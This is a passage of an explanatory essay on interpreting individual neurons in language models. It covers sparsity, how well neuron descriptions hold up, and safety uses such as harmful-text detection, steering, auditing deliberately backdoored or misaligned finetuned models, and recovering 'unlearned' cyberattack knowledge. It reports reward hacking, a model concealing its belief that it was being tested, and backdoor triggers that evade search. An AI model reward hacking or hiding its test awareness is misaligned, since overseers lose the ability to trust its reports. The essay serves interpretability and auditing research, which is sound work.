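Even if weak activations carried no information, a feature could still use hundreds of neurons. The 320 routed neurons that Goodfire's cut leaves in each layer could represent 320 features with one neuron each, or a single feature that strongly activates all of them. For example, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

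The number of neurons needed also varies widely between models. Inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, or about 14,000. The largest, with 27 billion, needed only 21.5%, but that is about 286,000 neurons. Part of the increase comes from depth, since the larger model has 62 layers and the smaller one has 18, but the number per layer also rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

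Larger models therefore use a smaller percentage of their neurons at once, but a larger number of them. They may represent more features on each token, for instance because they have split broad categories into narrower ones, or they may use more neurons for each feature. We can't distinguish these explanations from the number of active neurons alone.

Goodfire's model may be unusually favourable to sparsity, as it needed 12% of its active neurons while the largest Gemma 3 model, which has no experts, needed 21.5%. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also found that neurons in experts mix far fewer concepts than those in ordinary MLP layers, and linked this to the router, which activates only a few experts at a time. But *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found that sparsity in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B was comparable to that in models without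 experts.

### Is there anything in the weak activity?

Much of the weak activity is close to zero. Park and colleagues recorded one expert in the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has the same number and size of experts as Goodfire's model. About 55% of the expert's activations were between −0.003 and 0.003. Removing the weakest 95% affected only activations between −0.2 and 0.2. About 40% of the activations were therefore outside the near-zero range but still weak enough to be removed. That is about 205 of the expert's 512 neurons on an average token. If each had a strength of 0.05, their combined length would be 0.05 × √205, or 0.72, as large as one moderately active neuron. This activity could encode features spread across many neurons, but it could equally be noise.

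Training a model without weak activations shows whether it needs them. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) trained models in which each chosen expert uses only its most active neurons. These models did better on downstream tasks than ordinary mixture-of-experts models at both sizes tested. But using SoLU without LayerNorm made models considerably worse.

The difference may arise because the two designs restrict different things. SoLU shrinks any pattern spread over many neurons, however important it is. A rule that keeps the top neurons leaves their activations unchanged, so a feature that strongly activates a hundred of them can survive intact if the limit is high enough. The result therefore suggests that a good model doesn't need weak activations, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model needs broad features. It also doesn't show where an ordinary model keeps its features, because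 a model trained under this rule can move them onto fewer neurons.

Sparse weights would restrict broad codes more directly. Suppose training forces most weights to zero, so that only five neurons in a layer can write to each coordinate of the residual stream, and each neuron in the next MLP layer can read only five coordinates. Each later neuron can then receive direct contributions from at most 25 neurons in the earlier layer, so it can't collect a pattern spread over 300. If such a model had to be much larger than an ordinary one to perform equally well, the restriction on broad codes could be the reason, but so could having fewer non-zero weights to store anything in. A fair comparison would match the number of non-zero weights.

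In an existing model, Cammarata finds that looking at a neuron's weaker activations mostly adds related things. This is some evidence against a broad code, which should add unrelated ones. But someone reading examples one at a time would not notice a shift of 0.05. If a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 800 Arabic tokens and 800 others to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.025.

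The sparse probes of Ye, Suzuki and colleagues did somewhat worse when limited to the ten most active neurons on each token. The less active neurons therefore carry some information, although the model may not use it.

A more direct test would use the matched sentences from the circuit experiments. One could replace the weak activations for "The parents" with those from "The parent", leaving the strong ones unchanged. If this made the model more likely to continue with "is", the weak activations would be carrying information about the subject that the model uses. Repeating the test with random subsets of the weak activations would show whether the effect came from a few neurons or built up gradually over hundreds.

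## What can be read or changed through single neurons and small sets?

If a single neuron represents Arabic text, a researcher can label it "Arabic" and from then on read or change one number.

If three neurons represent the feature together, labels for single neurons can be misleading. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron that best detected a two-word phrase was almost never most active on that phrase, so a label based on its strongest activations would describe something else. Searching the labels for "social security" would probably miss the right neurons.

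Neuron labels are even less useful for a feature spread across hundreds of neurons. Suppose Arabic raises each of 300 neurons by 0.05, as in the previous section, and everything else makes each neuron vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. One neuron then detects Arabic with an AUC of 0.53, where guessing would give 0.5. Three neurons together reach 0.55, and the sum of all 300 reaches 0.89. To use that sum, a researcher needs a probe trained on labelled examples, or a learned dictionary if nobody knows in advance to look for Arabic.

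### The cost of searching without examples

An MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. The table shows how many sets of each size they can form and how long it would take to test them all at a thousand sets per second.

| Neurons in the set | Number of sets | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,336 | 14 seconds |
| 2 | 102,753,280 | 29 hours |
| 3 | 490,955,171,840 | 16 years |
| 4 | about 1.8 quadrillion | 56,000 years |

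Testing only neurons that are strongly active at the same time still leaves too many combinations. If 320 neurons are strongly active on a token, they form about 5.4 million triples on that token alone.

A researcher who has examples of the feature can shorten the search by scoring all 14,336 neurons one at a time and keeping the best 50, as Gurnee and colleagues did for their sparse probes. Testing all 19,600 triples of those 50 neurons takes 20 seconds at the same speed. The shortcut works if each neuron in the set responds noticeably to the feature by itself. It would miss a pair of neurons that are both active or both inactive on Arabic text, with only one active on other text, because neither neuron's activity alone distinguishes Arabic from other text.

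Researchers can also search for neurons by their effect on the model's answer. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, compared prompts to narrow down the neurons of Gemma-2-2B. Among the remaining neurons, it found roles, such as keeping track of an entity, that were not visible when looking at all the neurons together.

Both kinds of guidance require a concept or behaviour to look for. A dictionary doesn't, so it could still help discover features even if most of them use only a few neurons.

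### How well do descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour?

A description of a neuron is useful only if it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe the neurons. The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Guessing would score 50% if half the passages made the neuron fire.

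A judge can often tell a passage that activates a neuron from a random one even when the neuron's description is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its description says "places in America". If 2% of random passages mention an American place, a judge using this description would still pick the right passage about 99% of the time. Using passages about Utah instead of random ones would expose the mistake.

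Even an accurate judge may raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that make it fire and 5% of those that don't, only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out will make the neuron fire. A judge whose only errors are missed firings will raise no false alarms.

Simulation is harder, because the judge has to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and measured how much of the damage the simulated activations repaired. For strong activations, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair, not 73% of all the damage. If the test could repair at most 80% of the damage, for example, they repaired 58% of the total.

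A simulator can score above 73% without predicting how strongly a neuron fires, as long as it predicts where the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires at 4, 6, 8 and 10 on four tokens, and the damage on each token grows with the square of the error in the activation. Removing the neuron does 16 + 36 + 64 + 100 = 216 units of damage. If a simulator replaces all four activations with 7, 20 units remain, so it repairs 91% of the damage. If it also writes 7 on one token where the neuron was silent, it adds 49 units and the score falls to 68%.

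EleutherAI points out a weakness in the older version of this test, which measures the correlation between predicted and real activations. If a neuron fires on the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that predicts firing on every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Measuring damage instead should penalise these false positives, if the test includes enough passages where the neuron doesn't fire.

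In the last test, the researchers used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This requires a description to identify a real trigger, but not every trigger. A description that covered only one of a neuron's 20 features would still pass. A text written for this test can also contain far more triggers than ordinary writing, such as ten Colorado towns in one sentence.

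Other recent descriptions were less successful. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assumed that a neuron may have several meanings and wrote a separate description for each. One AI agent drafts a broad explanation from the texts that most activate the neuron, and another splits it into single conditions. The method groups similar conditions, and a further agent revises a description from each group over about five rounds, based on how well it predicts the activations. The table gives the range of average results over four layers of each model.

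| Model | Meanings per neuron | Correlation before revision | Correlation after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

A correlation of 0.39 corresponds to about 15% of the variance in a neuron's activations, and a correlation of 0.66 to about 44%. These scores can't be compared directly with Goodfire's 73%, because that figure concerns damage to the model and covers only strong activations.

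The number of meanings is also higher than Goodfire's finding that most neurons have a single dominant mode would suggest. But Liu and colleagues grouped written conditions by similarity of meaning, whereas Goodfire grouped activations by the circuits that produce and use them, and one computation may take several phrases to describe. Liu and colleagues also counted rare meanings the same as common ones.

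A description can correctly predict when a neuron fires but be wrong about how the neuron affects the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested this for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even for GPT-4's most confident explanations, changing the neuron had little or no effect on the model's use of the concept named in the explanation.

### Can one neuron carry different concepts at different strengths?

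If a neuron responds to several concepts, the strength of its activation may help distinguish them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) found that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept also responded to others, but often at different strengths. For a given neuron, the activations for each concept formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution that overlapped little with the others.

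Suppose a neuron's activations average 3 on legal text and 6 on recipes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. To suppress the legal concept, one can set the neuron to zero only when its activation is between 2 and 4. That range covers about 95% of its activations on legal text and almost none on recipes. Haider and colleagues found that editing only a range of activations still changed the target concept, but did much less damage to other concepts and to the model overall than switching off the whole neuron.

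Part of this advantage would exist even if the ranges meant nothing, because editing a range changes the neuron on fewer tokens. A good control would switch off the neuron on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. Even when the tested concepts overlap little, untested concepts may fall in the same range. If legal text makes up 0.1% of all tokens and the neuron is between 2 and 4 on another 2% of tokens, only about one in 21 activations in that range comes from legal text.

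It is also unclear whether the model itself uses the ranges. The neuron adds the same output vector at 3 as at 6, but half as strongly at 3, so on its own it can't add a legal concept at one strength and a cooking concept at the other. Three later neurons could together read the feature at 3 by computing ReLU(x − 2) − 2 × ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(x − 4), which is positive only when the earlier neuron's activation x is between 2 and 4. Finding such a group would be much stronger evidence that a range carries its own meaning.

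### Detecting harmful text

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models. Either an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using three kinds of information: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatic description of when it is active, and a J-lens readout of what it adds to the residual stream.

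The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches over the text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The gap between neurons and trained classifiers could mean that harmfulness is spread over many neurons, or that it is a collection of narrower features, as "athlete" was in Pythia, with a few neurons each for bomb-making, fraud, self-harm and so on. A classifier trained on examples of every kind can learn to use all of these features, whereas someone choosing neurons by description may overlook a category. Training a k-sparse probe on the same examples would help separate the explanations. If ten well-chosen neurons matched the full classifier, the gap would come from how the neurons were originally chosen. If accuracy kept rising until the probe used hundreds, either a broad code or many narrow categories could be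 responsible, and testing each kind of harm separately would help show which.

When labelled examples are available, it usually makes sense to train a probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way it is graded instead of doing the task. It was published less than two months before Goodfire's study of neurons, and the two share three authors. Training a probe doesn't require knowing how many neurons carry the signal, so the probe's success doesn't reveal the number.

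A classifier can use dictionary features as its inputs too. In an update on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers trained such classifiers on synthetic data to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, and found that they could be competitive with probes on the raw activations. The researchers applied a penalty that favours setting weights to zero, which makes it easier to see which features a classifier relies on.

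### Changing behaviour through one neuron

One can steer a model with a neuron by adding the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, whether or not the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap found that this works about as well as trained steering methods, so relative to other methods, neurons did better at steering than at detection.

One likely reason is that steering needs only one direction that moves the model toward the intended behaviour, while a detector has to recognise every case it might be given.

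Steering is a poor way to count the neurons that represent something, as it was with the neurons for Dallas and Texas. The *Neuron Persona Library* records a model's replies to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 MLP neurons pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

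A large change to the activation of almost any neuron that affects names, roles or styles of speech could change the answer, just as many different faults can stop a car. It would therefore be strange to conclude that tens of thousands of neurons represent the model's identity.

Pushing every pair of these neurons in all four combinations of up and down would produce about 391 billion replies. If the original experiment had taken a day, the experiment on pairs would take about 1,200 years.

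### Finding what finetuning changed

Someone who suspects that a model has a hidden behaviour often doesn't know what to search for. Shone and Dunlap addressed this by comparing each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Finetuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specific set of texts. Their method requires one comparison per neuron, or about 459,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

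They used models that researchers had deliberately given three kinds of flaw:

- A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a certain trigger.
- Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem to have nothing to do with the trait.

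The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and some of the methods worked from the weights. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This makes auditing much easier, since a description written for the base model will often still apply to the finetuned one. If a neuron for flattery becomes far more active after finetuning, an auditor can use its old label as a clue to what to investigate.

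These results are more useful evidence than detecting harmful text, because a backdoor is invisible until its trigger appears, while anyone can judge whether a passage is harmful by reading it.

It is also possible to audit a model without comparing neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. The method uses the whole vector, so it can in principle describe a feature however many neurons wrote it. On an automated benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines, sometimes without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

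The tool also helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. But the tool requires two extra language models and a great deal of training, whereas individual neurons are already part of the model that the auditor wants to understand. Training also rewards descriptions that make reconstruction possible, whether or not they are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

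### Restoring knowledge that a model seemed to have lost

Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge but keep its other abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026) reports that they examined 23 public versions of models trained this way. They tested the models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with a cyberattack.

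On the standard test, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most questions the original model had answered correctly.

The methods that scored best on the standard test created something like a backdoor. Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity and stayed weakly active on other text. Their output kept the model from computing the answer properly but left the knowledge in place. With other methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. It also performed worse on unrelated text.

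In some of the models, restoring a small group of changed neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons and that the recovery was partial.

A few dozen neurons were therefore enough to block or restore access to many facts, but as with fact editing, this doesn't show where the facts are stored. Suppose 300 neurons support an answer with a total strength of 3, and unlearning makes one other neuron add −10. Restoring that neuron brings the answer back, even though it contributed nothing to the answer before unlearning.

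The same example suggests that real deletion is harder because it would have to change the 300 neurons, many of which are also used for other facts. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think a method that truly erased the information might do badly on current tests because it would also damage related knowledge. They suggest keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the start of training.

### Could something important lie in a combination?

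Neel Nanda objects that neurons that look harmless may be dangerous in combination. This is hard to test directly because Llama 3.1 8B's neurons form about 105 billion pairs.

Cammarata replies that explanations of connected neurons constrain one another. Suppose a neuron labelled "Texas" receives its strongest input from one labelled "Dallas" and contributes most to one that promotes "Austin". The three labels then support each other. If the strongest input came from a neuron labelled "chemistry" instead, at least one of the labels would be wrong or incomplete.

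The connections also limit where a dangerous combination could go unnoticed. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks can jointly affect a model's plans only if something later in the model responds to the combination. If a later neuron does this, researchers can study its activations and would notice that it responds to an odd mixture. To find such neurons, they would need to examine about 459,000 neurons instead of 105 billion pairs.

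This makes the problem much smaller, but several possibilities remain. An attention head, rather than a neuron, could respond to the combination. Hundreds of later neurons could each respond to it slightly, so that none looks unusual. Or a single neuron could respond to a combination that never occurs in the texts researchers have studied, so its description would cover only its other, more ordinary role.

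In 2023, OpenAI found that its automatic explanations of neurons worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Cammarata now reports that his results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, are similar to those for Qwen3-32B. Hindustan Times still considers it too early to tell whether his approach will work for the millions of neurons in frontier models.

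Unusual inputs are a more serious difficulty, because a description summarises the texts on which somebody observed the neuron. testingthewaters proposes, as a minimum, that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt. One suggested test is to generate a random artificial environment, show the model a series of observations from it, and ask it to predict the next one. The model can't have memorised the answer, and no description of a neuron could have been based on that environment.

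Goodfire's own results are a reason to take this seriously. If an agent can write a text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens, someone who wants to misuse the model can too, and such strong activations may have different effects from ordinary ones.

Backdoors are even harder to find this way. If the trigger is a random string of eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a corpus of 10 billion tokens will almost certainly not contain the right one. Comparing the model with its base version can reveal the changed neurons without knowing the trigger, but a model that had the backdoor from the start has no clean version to compare it with.
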